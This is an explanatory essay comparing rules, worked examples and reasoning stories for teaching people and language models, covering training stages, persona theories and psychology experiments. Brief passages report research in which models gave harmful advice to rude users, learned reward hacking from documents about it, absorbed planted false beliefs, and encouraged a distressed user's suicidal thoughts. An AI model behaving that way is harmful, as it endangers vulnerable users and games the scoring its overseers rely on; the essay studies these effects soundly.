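# Does Training on Stories of Worked Reasoning Improve How People and Language Models Reason?

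## The question and how it can be tested

People learn to reason partly from general advice, such as "don't judge by a single case", and partly by following somebody who reasons well, in a classroom, a textbook solution or a detective novel. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that contains both kinds of material. Psychologists have long compared rules with examples for teaching people to think, and developers of language models now face a similar choice when they select training text.

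The question concerns reasoning habits, which are things a reasoner tends to do unprompted across many tasks, such as checking a result or looking for opposing evidence. A habit differs from an epistemic norm, which is a standard for forming beliefs well. For example, a student can recite the norm that a large sample deserves more weight than a small one and still dismiss a restaurant after one bad meal.

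### One norm in four forms

The norm about samples is a good example because statisticians can state exactly why it holds. Suppose a share *p* of all kettles of some model fail. The share of failures in a random sample of *n* kettles typically differs from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If *p* is 3%, the typical difference is 17 percentage points for a sample of one kettle and 0.4 points for a sample of 2,000.

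The case that follows is invented. Nadia must choose between two kettles, the Arden and the Brook. An explicit rule would give her a general statement of the norm, with no case worked through:

> A large random sample gives a better estimate than a small one, so give it more weight.

A demonstration shows a case and the right answer, without the reasons:

> Ruth's Arden broke within a week. In a survey of owners picked at random, 60 of 2,000 Ardens and 180 of 2,000 Brooks had failed. Nadia should buy the Arden.

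A worked example adds the steps and reasons that lead to the answer:

> Nadia wants the kettle that is less likely to fail. Ruth's kettle is a sample of one. The survey covers 2,000 Ardens, of which 60 failed (3.00%), and 2,000 Brooks, of which 180 failed (9.00%). Adding Ruth's kettle to the Ardens makes 61 failures in 2,001, or 3.05%. The surveyors picked owners at random, so nothing suggests that the figures are biased. Nadia should buy the Arden.

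And a reasoning story is a narrative in which a character meets the problem and the text shows how she thinks it through:

> Nadia already had the Brook kettle in her basket. Ruth's Arden had died within a week, and Ruth had been furious about it for most of lunch. Then Nadia remembered the survey, which had found 60 failures in 2,000 Ardens and 180 in 2,000 Brooks. But Ruth's really did break, she thought, so she added it to the count, making 61 in 2,001. That raised the Arden's failure rate from 3.00% to 3.05%. She had let one kettle outweigh the rest because she'd heard about it at lunch. She wondered whether the survey was any good and scrolled down to check. The surveyors had picked owners at random, so she put the Brook back and took the Arden.

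The story contains the same numbers and reasons as the worked example. It also has a person who starts with the wrong inclination, is tempted to follow it, looks for a way to keep it, and then gives it up.

### Three questions in one

Whether stories of this kind improve reasoning is three questions. One is whether such training changes habits at all. A learner who finishes Nadia's story and then picks the Arden has got one answer right, but the habit has changed only if the same learner looks for the larger sample when asked about something else without a hint.

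Another question is whether the story form adds anything to the reasons it contains. There is some reason to think so. In *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, Mar, Li and colleagues (2021) pooled experiments with more than 33,000 participants and found that people understood and recalled stories better than essays. They describe a story as following a character's goals through events in order of time and cause, and an essay as stating a theme and elaborating it. Stories also tend to deal with familiar matters, which lets readers fill in what the text leaves out, and they stir more emotion. But readers can remember Nadia without weighing evidence as she did, and the worked example might improve their judgement as much as the story does.

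The remaining question is whether learning transfers, meaning whether a learner can use it on problems unlike those in training. A learner who applies a lesson about kettles to toasters shows near transfer. An example of far transfer is applying the same lesson a month later by refusing to judge a job applicant on one nervous interview. The review *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) sorts a century of transfer research along nine dimensions and argues that a single figure for the effect of far transfer makes no sense, because studies differ on so many of these dimensions at once. A finding that a habit transfers therefore means little without a description of how the test differed from the training.

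### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous collection of documents and predicts, at each point, the next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the penalty. Developers call the result a base model.

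*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the usual explanation of why learning to predict the next word could teach reasoning. If a document asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution, a model can reliably continue it only if it has learned the method of long multiplication. Fiction works similarly. In the paper's example, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a post that he secretly wants, and a good continuation depends on what each of them knows and intends. By the same argument, a model will predict the next line of Nadia's story better if it captures how a careful shopper changes her mind. This gives a reason to expect that stories can teach patterns of reasoning, though it doesn't settle whether the model will use those patterns when it answers as an assistant.

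Many developers then add midtraining, a late stage of training on selected data. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and the final fine-tuning that uses more specialised data, and says it is usually shorter than the phase before it and longer than the one after. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, list its usual aims as improving mathematics, coding, reasoning and work with long texts. The Allen Institute for AI used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining in Olmo 3, a family of models whose complete training data it has published (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). The midtraining data included reasoning traces, the text that a model writes, or trains on, between a question and its answer. Some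 of those traces came from a set the team built around seven mental skills, including evaluating one's own work and backtracking.

A base model continues documents but doesn't yet answer people reliably. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further to predict the words of chosen example texts, mostly conversations between a user and a helpful assistant. This stage shapes the character that a chat model plays by default, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant persona. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

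Developers can also use synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on model-written texts that look like ordinary documents rather than chats. The experiments in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 such documents, including news articles, textbook passages and scripts, for each fact the researchers wanted a model to absorb. Even for plain facts, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that the method often, but not always, produces what they count as genuine belief.

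Stories can be used at nearly all of these stages. Pretraining data already contain them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on fictional stories as synthetic documents before fine-tuning it on general conversations. They wanted to improve the model's ethical conduct, not its reasoning, but they give a reason for the format that applies to both: a document can follow a train of careful thought at length, without the turn-taking of a chat. *Story Imprinting* (2026) mainly used supervised fine-tuning on conversations in which the user asks for a story and the assistant replies with it, though some further runs trained on the stories as plain documents. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own output, so there is no place to insert stories, but it can still strengthen or weaken a habit that the model picked up from them earlier.

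Every language model has already been trained on millions of stories and worked solutions, so an experiment can only measure the effect of additional stories. The same limit applies to psychology studies of adults, who have also encountered both before.

### A fair comparison

An experimenter could test whether stories teach more than rules by giving some learners the rule, some stories, some both and some neither. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) used nearly this design on people in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, with worked examples in place of stories. Adding three more groups would make the result easier to interpret.

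| Group | What the learner reads |
|---|---|
| Untrained | Nothing |
| Filler | Unrelated text |
| Mention | One sentence naming the norm, then filler |
| Rule | The rule explained, then filler |
| Story | Reasoning stories, then filler |
| Rule and story | Both |
| Worked example | The reasons from the stories without character or plot, then filler |

The filler keeps the amount of reading equal in every group except the untrained one. Without it, the group given both the rule and the stories would also have had the most practice, and the extra practice alone might explain a gain.

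*N*, *R*, *S* and *B* are the average scores of the groups that read filler, the rule, stories, and both. *S* − *N* is the effect of stories alone, and *B* − *R* is what they add for a learner who already has the rule. If the scores were 40, 55, 55 and 60 (invented numbers), stories would add 15 points alone but only 5 on top of the rule, which would suggest that the two teach much the same thing. If *B* were 80 instead, stories would add 25 points on top of the rule, so each would have made the other more effective. These four scores can't show whether the story form matters, because the stories contain reasons as well as a plot. Testing that requires comparing the story group with the worked-example group.

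That comparison is fair only if the two texts differ only in form, and stories and essays seldom do. Mar and colleagues noted whether the researchers in each experiment they analysed had tried to match content and reading difficulty. In *Story Imprinting*, the researchers generated a dialogue first and then had a model write narration around it, so that they could vary the telling without changing the dialogue. It is harder to isolate a single difference in large training runs. Ettinger and colleagues trained one trial version of their model with reasoning traces and example instructions in the midtraining data and another with neither, at the same total length. The average test score was 50.7 with the added data and 48.8 without it. Because the two kinds of data were added together, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the traces.

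The untrained and filler groups guard against a different mistake, crediting the stories with behavior that would have appeared without them. In one experiment, *Story Imprinting* trained assistants on stories in which helpful characters began giving harmful advice after an insult, then tested whether the assistants would do the same. One of the two models gave some harmful advice to rude users even without training on such stories, apparently because it treated the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safer advice.

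The mention group is there because naming the norm may also be enough to change behaviour. A person who reads the words "sample size" just before a test can guess what the experimenter is after. A similar problem arises with models. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) but never demonstrated it. This training could increase or decrease the models' reward hacking.

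Test problems should differ from the training texts in both subject and format, as they did in *Story Imprinting*. Its models were trained on whole stories, each given in a single reply, and tested in long conversations about situations that appeared in none of the stories. Published test questions carry an extra risk with models. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) gave language models a question that Tversky and Kahneman designed in 1974, about two post offices, one that records the average height of 25 men a day and another that records the average height of 100. A model may well have been trained on that question and its answer, in which case a correct reply would show memory rather than judgement. Ettinger and colleagues searched their midtraining data for test questions and found entire test sets. After they removed the copies, scores fell on some tests but rose on one set of school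 mathematics problems.

The result of a training run also depends partly on chance, so the experimenter should repeat the run. *Story Imprinting* reports four runs with different random seeds for each set of stories. Testing one trained model in hundreds of conversations measures that model precisely, but still gives only one sample of the training method's results.

### What to measure

The simplest measure is frequency, which is how often the learner raises the norm unprompted in problems where it applies. Quality is how well the learner then uses it. "One kettle could just be bad luck" is a start, while a good answer identifies both samples and explains why one is the better guide. Frequency and quality need separate scores, because training might only make a learner say "sample size" more often. Quality scores can also mislead when comparing groups. If only the best reasoners in an untrained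 group raise the norm, that group's few answers will score very well, and a trained group in which nearly everyone raises it will look worse than it is.

Frequent use of a rule or habit is weak evidence of better reasoning without a count of false alarms, which are uses where it does not apply. Suppose all 2,000 reports on the Arden came from the maker's own website, and the maker had deleted the complaints. The sample would be large but biased. A learner who objects that it is too small is repeating a phrase without understanding it, while one who trusts it because of its size has not learned that a sample must also be representative. Habits of doubt and checking can also be misapplied, as when a model hedges about 7 × 8 or rechecks a correct answer until it rejects it.

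Testing transfer requires a series of tests increasingly distant from the training in subject, format and time. Persistence means that the habit lasts. In people, this should be tested weeks later, preferably somewhere that doesn't remind them of the lesson. In models, further training could weaken the habit, so Kutasov and colleagues followed the effects of their documents and stories through a later stage of reinforcement learning.

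The last test is whether training changes the final answer. A model trained on examples of careful reasoners may write "wait, let me check that" and then give the same answer it would have given anyway. The experimenter has to check whether trained learners choose the Arden kettle more often when it is the better one, and whether they stop choosing it when the survey turns out to be worthless.

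## Theories of what a reasoning story teaches

Psychologists have several accounts of how a reader could pick up a habit from Nadia's story, and they disagree about whether the story should work better than the rule or the worked example. Language model researchers have their own accounts, which start from how training changes a model's predictions. Philosophers of literature have mostly raised objections.

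### How people might learn from a story

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, starts from the fact that working memory can hold only a few new items at once. A beginner trying to solve a problem has to keep track of the goal, the current position, the gap between them and the moves that might close it. This leaves little capacity for noticing what kind of problem it is. A beginner studying a finished solution doesn't have to search for one, and can use that capacity to learn the pattern. The theory therefore predicts that beginners will learn more from worked examples than from spending the same time on unsolved problems. This advantage should shrink with experience, because experts already know the pattern and gain little from studying it again.

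On this account, a story like Nadia's should teach less than a worked example with the same numbers, because Ruth's fury over lunch takes up attention and has no bearing on sample size. But Mar and colleagues found that people understand and remember stories more easily than essays, which should free some capacity. The theory doesn't predict which effect is larger. It does suggest that a plot is worth the attention it takes only where it conveys some of the reasoning, as the lunch does when it explains why one kettle seemed so important.

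A reader may also learn a story's solution but fail to think of it later. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a story about a general who must capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would destroy a full army, so he sends small groups down many roads at once. The readers then tried to solve a medical problem in which rays strong enough to destroy a tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. They tended to find this answer if the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Only about a fifth used the story without a hint, which is the result that matters for a reasoning habit.

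Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, proposed that unprompted use depends on a schema, a description of a type of problem and its solution without the details of any one case. Summarising a single story, or reading it with a statement of the underlying principle, did little to help people form a schema. People who compared two stories often worked out the schema themselves, and the statement of the principle did help them. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), the experimenters graded what these readers wrote about the similarities between their two stories. The more fully someone had described the shared solution, the more likely they were to solve the medical problem, with or without a hint. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since people who are good at such puzzles may do well at both tasks.

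On this view, reading Nadia's story once should teach the reader something about kettles. Reading a second story, in which somebody judges a job applicant on one nervous interview, should help much more, especially if the reader compares the two.

Albert Bandura's theory of observational learning emphasizes the person in the story. Bandura argued that people learn new behaviour by watching others, without having to try it or be rewarded for it themselves. They must pay attention to what the other person does, remember it, be able to reproduce it and have a reason to do so. Seeing the other person succeed can give them that reason. On this theory, a story has an advantage over a worked example because it gives readers someone to identify with and shows what happens to her.

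Reasoning is hard to observe. A student can't watch a mathematician decide to abandon an approach the way an apprentice tailor can watch a master cut cloth. Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman made this point in their work on cognitive apprenticeship in the late 1980s. They proposed that the expert think aloud, then coach the student through similar tasks and gradually withdraw the help. One of their examples was the mathematics teacher Alan Schoenfeld, who invited students to bring him problems he had never seen and worked on them in front of the class, including the attempts that failed. Their account implies that a story which shows a character's thoughts should teach more than a demonstration which shows only her choice. It also implies that a story can provide only part of what the student needs, since it can supply the thinking aloud but not the coaching.

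Stories have the smallest role in the formalist view, which is that people reason with abstract rules they already have in rough form. Almost everyone accepts, for instance, that ten tosses are better evidence about a coin than one. A teacher should therefore be able to improve a rule by stating it properly, and people should then reason better about every subject to which it applies. Examples would still help people recognise where a rule fits, but their subject shouldn't matter much. The rival view is that people learn rules tied to particular subjects, so a lesson about kettles would help them reason only about kettles. Fong and colleagues designed their experiments to decide between the two views.

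### What next-word prediction rewards

For language models the argument can begin with a formula. The training loss for a document adds up the penalties for all its words:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(next word | earlier words)

Every step in a character's thinking is part of this sum, so training pushes the model to predict the steps as well as the conclusion. Suppose a character in a story checks a finished calculation, and the model gives that checking step a probability of 0.02. If we treat the step as a single word, its loss is −ln 0.02, or 3.91. If training raises the probability to 0.2, the loss falls to 1.61.

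Training pushes a model hardest toward steps to which it gave a low probability. A model computes a score for each possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct word has probability *p*, the slope of the loss with respect to that word's score is *p* − 1, which is −0.98 when *p* is 0.02 and −0.8 when *p* is 0.2. The slope is close to zero when the model already predicts a step with near certainty, so the model learns almost nothing from that step. Stories should therefore have the most effect when they show habits that the model doesn't yet have.

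Small changes like this also add up over a long answer. If a solution contains five sums and the model's chance of checking each one is independent of the others, the chance of at least one check rises from 10% to 67%.

The formula has two limits as an argument for stories. Training raises the probability of a check in the setting where the check appeared, here a third-person story. Whether the probability also rises in a chat about a tax return depends on how similarly the model represents the two settings internally, which the formula does not specify. The formula also gives every word the same weight. Much of Nadia's story is about lunch and shopping, so a worked example of the same length would contain more reasoning for the model to learn from. Cognitive load theory leads to a similar conclusion about people for a different reason.

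Training on a rule, such as "careful people check their sums", changes different probabilities than training on a story does. It makes "check" more likely after "careful people", so the model becomes more likely to talk about checking. Because the sentence contains no sum or check, the rule can change what the model does after a sum only if the model applies the stated fact to its own behaviour.

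### When a stated rule can change behaviour

Models can sometimes do out-of-context reasoning, which *Tell, don't show* (2023) defines as reasoning about facts that are not in the text the model is currently processing. The model may combine the facts when it answers, or it may already have derived one from another during training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) gives a standard example in which researchers train a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot called Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompt the model as Pangolin, it answers in German, although the training text never demonstrated this behaviour.

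The ability is fragile. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found that models failed at such tasks after ordinary fine-tuning on the descriptions. They succeeded once the researchers added many paraphrases of each description, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Even then, the models only partly succeeded when they had to link two facts. For example, one document named the company that made Pangolin, another said which language Pangolin used, and the prompt mentioned only the company.

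Applying the rule about samples requires links of this kind. A model that has read "careful reasoners give large samples more weight" has to connect careful reasoners with itself, then recognize that a question about kettles involves two samples. Training it on a document that describes the assistant itself as giving large samples more weight would remove one of the links. If this account is right, rules should work best when developers state them in many wordings and as facts about the model. Those experiments used older models, so they are better evidence of which conditions help than of what current models can do.

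Rules and demonstrations could also help each other. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of several invented chatbots, including one called Axolotl that favours words beginning with a vowel, and then trained it in rounds to write that way. After four rounds, half of its words began with a vowel. A model that had never read the descriptions needed seven rounds to reach that share. The description seems to have given the model a ready explanation for the examples. If reasoning habits work the same way, a model that has read the rule about samples should learn faster from Nadia's story. Favouring words that begin with a vowel is much simpler than weighing evidence, though, and a model can do it without judging when the habit applies.

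### Stories as evidence about a character

The persona account explains why a few texts might change a model's behaviour broadly. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values, style and other characteristics that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. A model lowers its training loss by inferring these characteristics. Marks and colleagues argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in this way during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant.

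The inference follows Bayes' rule:

*P*(character | text) ∝ *P*(text | character) × *P*(character)

Suppose, for example, that careful writers check half of their sums and hasty writers check 1%, and that a model initially gives a 2% probability to the writer being careful. It will then predict a check after a sum with about 2% probability. After one check, the probability that the writer is careful rises to just over half.

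Suppose that training on stories raises the probability of a check from 0.02 to 0.2, as before. The model could have learned that all kinds of writers check more often. Or it could have kept its estimates of each kind's habits and raised the starting probability that a writer is careful from 2% to 39%, which also gives 0.2. These two changes have different effects on other habits. If careful writers admit doubt in 40% of answers and hasty ones in 5%, the second change also raises the rate of admitted doubt from about 6% to 19%, even if nobody in the stories admits doubt.

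The persona account's most distinctive prediction is that a text that shows one habit should also bring out other habits of the same kind of character. Models sometimes generalise this way. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer with 19th-century bird names, and the model began to behave as though it lived in that century.

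Some evidence also comes from models' internal activity. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors, which are directions in that activity that correspond to character traits, form early in pretraining. These early directions could still strengthen a trait in the finished chat model. If careful reasoning has its own direction, stories could strengthen it rather than create it. But a persona may not be stable. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation with a simulated user in distress in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its assistant persona and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. A reasoning habit that belongs to the assistant persona could fade in a similar conversation.

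This account doesn't fully explain how stories would teach the assistant. Conversations in which the assistant checks its work are direct evidence about the assistant, but Nadia's story is evidence about Nadia, or about an author who likes to write about careful shoppers. *Story Imprinting* notes that its own training texts also contain no direct information about the assistant. For Nadia's habit to carry over, the model must represent her and the assistant in overlapping ways, so it should matter how much the character resembles the assistant, which the same paper tests.

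### Why stories may teach the wrong lesson

All these accounts assume that the character in the story reasons well. But a writer who knows the ending and chooses the clues can make almost any way of thinking succeed. Sherlock Holmes is the usual example. HiLobrow's *The Abductive Method* observes that his hunches are always correct only because he is fictional. McCuskey's introduction to a book on Holmes lists writers who have nonetheless used the stories to teach scientific method, including one who used them to explain quantum physics.

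This objection can be stated precisely for a language model. Suppose hunches turn out to be right in a share *q* of the training stories, and the model assigns probability *p* to a hunch being right. The average loss on the outcome is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. If nine in ten fictional hunches succeed but only three in ten real ones do, a model trained on the fiction will learn 0.9 for such stories, and nothing in the loss corrects this. The model may then be overconfident about hunches in real questions.

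Stories can give a distorted picture of good habits in the same way. A check that finds nothing is dull to read, so authors tend to leave it out, and a learner may conclude that checking nearly always reveals a mistake, which would encourage false alarms. Nadia's story avoids this because she checks how the surveyors chose the owners and finds no problem. Observational learning theory suggests that readers would be more likely to copy her if the story ended with her Arden still working ten years later, but that ending would justify her choice with a sample of one kettle, which is the mistake the story warns against.

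Greg Currie, a philosopher at the University of York, doubts that authors know how good thinking works. In *Cracks in the glass* he compares a novelist to a ski instructor who teaches from an animated cartoon. Unlike a film of a champion, a cartoon shows only what somebody believes or wishes about skiing. His main example is Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, in which a father pictures his daughter as a shining sea creature and can then treat her rightly. Currie sees little reason to think that such an image would help a real father. He limits his argument to thinking about people and explicitly excludes thinking about numbers. It therefore doesn't apply to Nadia's arithmetic, but it does apply to the moment when she notices why Ruth's kettle had swayed her and changes her mind, because we have only the author's word that people can do this.

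Readers may fail to notice such problems because the story feels complete. In *Narrative Explanation*, Velleman (2003) argues that a series of events becomes a story by arousing an emotion in the audience and then resolving it. A chain of causes is not enough, because it has no natural end. Nor is it always necessary. In a tale from Aristotle, a murderer dies when a statue of his victim falls on him. The death is an accident, but it seems to make sense because it satisfies our indignation. Velleman concludes that an audience that has settled its feelings about events can believe it understands how they came about, so that "it mistakes emotional closure for intellectual closure". He considers this especially dangerous because people usually treat a good explanation as evidence that an account is true, so a lawyer's story may persuade a jury without giving it a good reason to believe the account.

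Currie applies the idea to the smaller step from a character's thought to her action. A well-written passage can get the reader to accept that step without giving any reason to think the thought would work. He adds that people scrutinise a text less when it has little to do with their own lives, as with most fiction. He cites an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in which participants read a crime report, with false details shown in red, and then recommended a prison sentence. Those who had to do another task while reading recommended longer sentences when the false details made the crime look worse, even though they knew red meant false.

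The reader could even become more confident without learning anything. In *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), Currie warns that fiction offers "an easily won certainty about mental events" (quoted in Lamarque's review). Readers are told what Nadia thinks, which doesn't happen with a real colleague. Currie also suggests that readers may only be pretending to learn, without realising it. Gilmore (2022), in *Commentary on Fiction*, points out that this would be worse than learning nothing, just as wrongly believing that a medicine works is worse than not knowing whether it does.

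### Replies to the objection

The suggestion about pretence is the weakest part of the case. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2020), in a review of *Imagining and Knowing*, replies that learning during a pretence can still be real. A pilot can learn a real landing procedure in a simulator. Currie's position is more moderate than the objection might suggest. In *Conversation with Greg Currie* (2024), he says that he and his colleagues reanalysed 130 studies and found small cognitive benefits from reading fiction, although some of these might be brief effects of having just read a story.

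Imagined events can also be informative. Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Fiction*, note that we often need to know how a plan might fail before it does, and that we find out by imagining it going wrong. Their example is *Fail Safe*, a 1964 film about an accidental nuclear attack. The film also shows the method's weakness, because its accident depends on getting the real safety procedures wrong. This error was discoverable because somebody could compare the film with the procedures.

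Readers can check Nadia's reasons in the same way. They can work out for themselves that 61 failures in 2,001 kettles is 3.05%, and that a random sample is a better guide than a friend's bad luck. When a reasoning story is about evidence and gives all of it, readers can test the argument separately from the plot. Holmes stories often don't allow this, because the detective has seen something the reader hasn't.

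Prescott-Couch (2024), in *Narrative Understanding*, accepts much of the criticism. He agrees that stories rarely make their explanation explicit and seldom mention rival ones. But he argues that understanding takes more than correct information. Someone who understands why an event happened can also work out what would have happened if things had been different. He compares a story to a phone book sorted by number, which holds the same entries as an ordinary one but lets you find out who called. A story might likewise arrange familiar facts so that a reader can use them more easily. This argument supports using stories to practise a norm the reader already accepts, but it gives no reason to trust a story about whether the norm is right.

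Boyd replies in *Learning from Fiction?* that audiences, critics and rival storytellers do test fiction. But those tests may select for the wrong thing, because audiences reward stories that satisfy them, and on Velleman's account that satisfaction is the source of the mistake.

A more practical reply is to write different stories, in which some hunches should fail, some checks should find nothing, and some questions should stay open. Velleman discusses a story from Herodotus that leaves a question open. The captured Egyptian king Psammenitus watches in silence as his daughter passes as a slave and his son goes to his execution, then breaks down at the sight of an old servant. Herodotus doesn't say why, and readers have proposed explanations ever since. An author could also write the character's reasoning first and then draw the result at random with realistic odds, so that the author doesn't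 control the outcome. Schoenfeld did something similar by working on problems whose answers he didn't know.

When a language model trains on a story that includes a mistake, the training loss covers the mistake as well as the correction, so Nadia's story makes a model slightly more likely to favour the wrong kettle at first. On the persona account, the story shows a character who is easily swayed and then recovers, and a model may copy both traits. A developer could partly avoid this by leaving the mistaken passages out of the loss, so that the model reads them without learning to produce them.

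### What each account predicts

Several of these accounts could be true at once, but they imply different choices of training text, and certain results would count against each of them.

| Account | What should work best | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Worked examples, for beginners | Beginners learn as much from unsolved problems |
| Schema induction | Comparing two or more stories on different subjects | One story transfers as widely as two |
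| Observational learning | A character whose thoughts the reader can follow | Showing only the character's choices works as well |
| Formalist view | The rule itself, with or without examples | Training helps only with subjects like those in the examples |
| Next-word loss | Many texts that show the habit where it belongs | The habit becomes no more frequent even in similar texts |
| Out-of-context reasoning | Rules in many wordings, stated as facts about the model | Models describe the rule correctly but never follow it |
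| Persona account | Stories about characters who resemble the assistant | Resemblance makes no difference, or one habit never brings related ones with it |
| Hindsight objection | Stories with failed hunches, uneventful checks and open endings | Stories in which every hunch succeeds don't make learners trust hunches more |

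## Experiments on people with rules and worked examples

Most research on learning from examples concerns school mathematics and compares examples with practice. Far fewer studies compare examples with rules. The main exception is Fong and colleagues' work on the law of large numbers, the statistical principle behind Nadia's choice of kettle.

### Worked examples against practice

In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper reported what psychologists now call the worked-example effect, in experiments on algebra. A typical problem of this kind asks a student to rearrange (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d* so that *a* stands alone. One group studied a finished solution (multiply both sides by *c*, then subtract *b*, which gives *a* = *cd* − *b*), solved a similar problem, and continued with further pairs. The other group solved every problem themselves. According to Matuschak's notes on *The Use of Worked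 Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving*, the last experiment held study time equal, and students who had studied solutions took about half as long and made a fifth as many errors on a later test of similar problems. They had no such advantage on problems that differed even modestly from the ones they had studied, so the original effect was fast learning of a procedure, with no sign of transfer.

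Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined 181 results from 55 studies, after screening more than 8,000 abstracts. They found an average effect of *g* = 0.48. The measure is

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂)/*s*

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two groups' average scores, *s* is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and *J* is a correction for small samples that is usually just below 1 (about 0.98 for two groups of 20). If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, an effect of 0.48 is a gain of about 5 points. If scores also follow a bell curve, the average student in the worked-example group does better than 68% of the comparison group. The University of Delaware, where Barbieri works, describes the same result as a gain of 18 percentile points. There is still a lot of overlap. A randomly chosen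 student from the worked-example group would beat a randomly chosen student from the other group about 63% of the time.

The effects behind the average also vary widely, so a teacher who adopts worked examples can't count on a gain of 0.48. In a poster on an earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues (2022) reported effects from −1.80 to 4.66, with 41 of 185 below zero. They estimated that 94% of the variation came from real differences between the studies and 6% from chance in sampling students.

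Barbieri and colleagues looked for features of the studies that might explain the differences. Worked examples helped about equally whether students used them to learn something new or to practise something they had already met. Correct examples alone had larger effects than incorrect examples or a mixture of the two. Surprisingly, studies that prompted students to explain the examples to themselves found smaller effects than studies that didn't, perhaps because the prompts took time and attention away from the solution. But the analysis compares different studies, which could also have differed in their students, material or test difficulty. The advantage of correct examples is also uncertain, because the type of example made no statistically significant difference in the earlier version of the analysis.

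A later meta-analysis, *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025), combined 177 results from experiments that compared incorrect examples with correct ones or with problem-solving. Incorrect examples had an average advantage of 0.136 standard deviations, which would put the average student at about the 55th percentile of the comparison group. They worked better when students got an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. Prompts to explain may therefore be useful for wrong solutions even if they are unnecessary for right ones. If the same is true of stories, an author who has Nadia put the wrong kettle in her basket should also make clear why it was wrong, as her story does.

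The benefit of worked examples also depends on what the learner already knows. Cognitive load theory predicts that they will help beginners most. In the extreme case, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect, more knowledgeable students learn better without the extra help. Someone who can already rearrange equations has to read each step of a solution and match it to a method they would have used anyway. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod tested the prediction in a meta-analysis of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, described in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*. Beginners did better with more support than with less, by about half a standard deviation. Learners with more knowledge tended to do better with less support.

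The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that "expertise" here means knowledge of a narrow task, which even a twelve-year-old can have. An experienced doctor may be a beginner at judging samples. This makes it hard to predict how much adults will gain from examples of good everyday reasoning, because most have some grasp of the relevant norms but few have studied them.

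For the choice between rules and examples, the main weakness of this research is that it compared students who studied worked solutions with students who solved problems alone. The first group saw more correct reasoning, and the average effect of 0.48 indicates that seeing it helped, but a clear statement of the method without an example might have helped as much. The tests measured success at mathematics problems, mostly as the percentage of correct answers. They did not measure reasoning habits, such as whether a student who has found that *a* = *cd* − *b* checks the result by substituting it into the original equation.

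### The law of large numbers

Fong and colleagues compared the two kinds of teaching directly. They recruited 347 people from suburban New Jersey (229 adults and 118 high school students) and randomly assigned them in small groups to five conditions.

The rule group read four pages about samples and the law of large numbers, then watched a demonstration. An experimenter drew gumballs from a glass urn in which 70% were blue and 30% red, taking four samples of one gumball, four of four and four of 25. By the formula for Nadia's kettles, the percentage of blue gumballs in a sample typically differs from the urn's 70% by 46 percentage points for one gumball, 23 for four and 9 for 25. The experimenter wrote each result on a blackboard so that everyone could see that the larger samples came closer to 70%. The draws came out as expected in every session, which the researchers admit was lucky.

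The examples group read three everyday problems, each followed by an analysis. Another group received both the rule and the examples. A fourth, the mention group, read only a one-sentence definition of the law and a brief example about opinion polls. A control group received no training.

Everyone then had 80 minutes to write answers to 18 problems, and the law of large numbers applied to 15 of them. In one, which is close to Nadia's problem, the Caldwells must choose between a Volvo and a Saab when a large sample favours one make and a small sample favours the other. Another concerns Keith, who sees two slot machines at a petrol station in Nevada. An old man who has played them for years tells him that the left one gives an even chance and the right one is fixed against the player. Keith plays each for a couple of minutes, loses on the left, wins on the right, and concludes that the old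 man has them the wrong way round.

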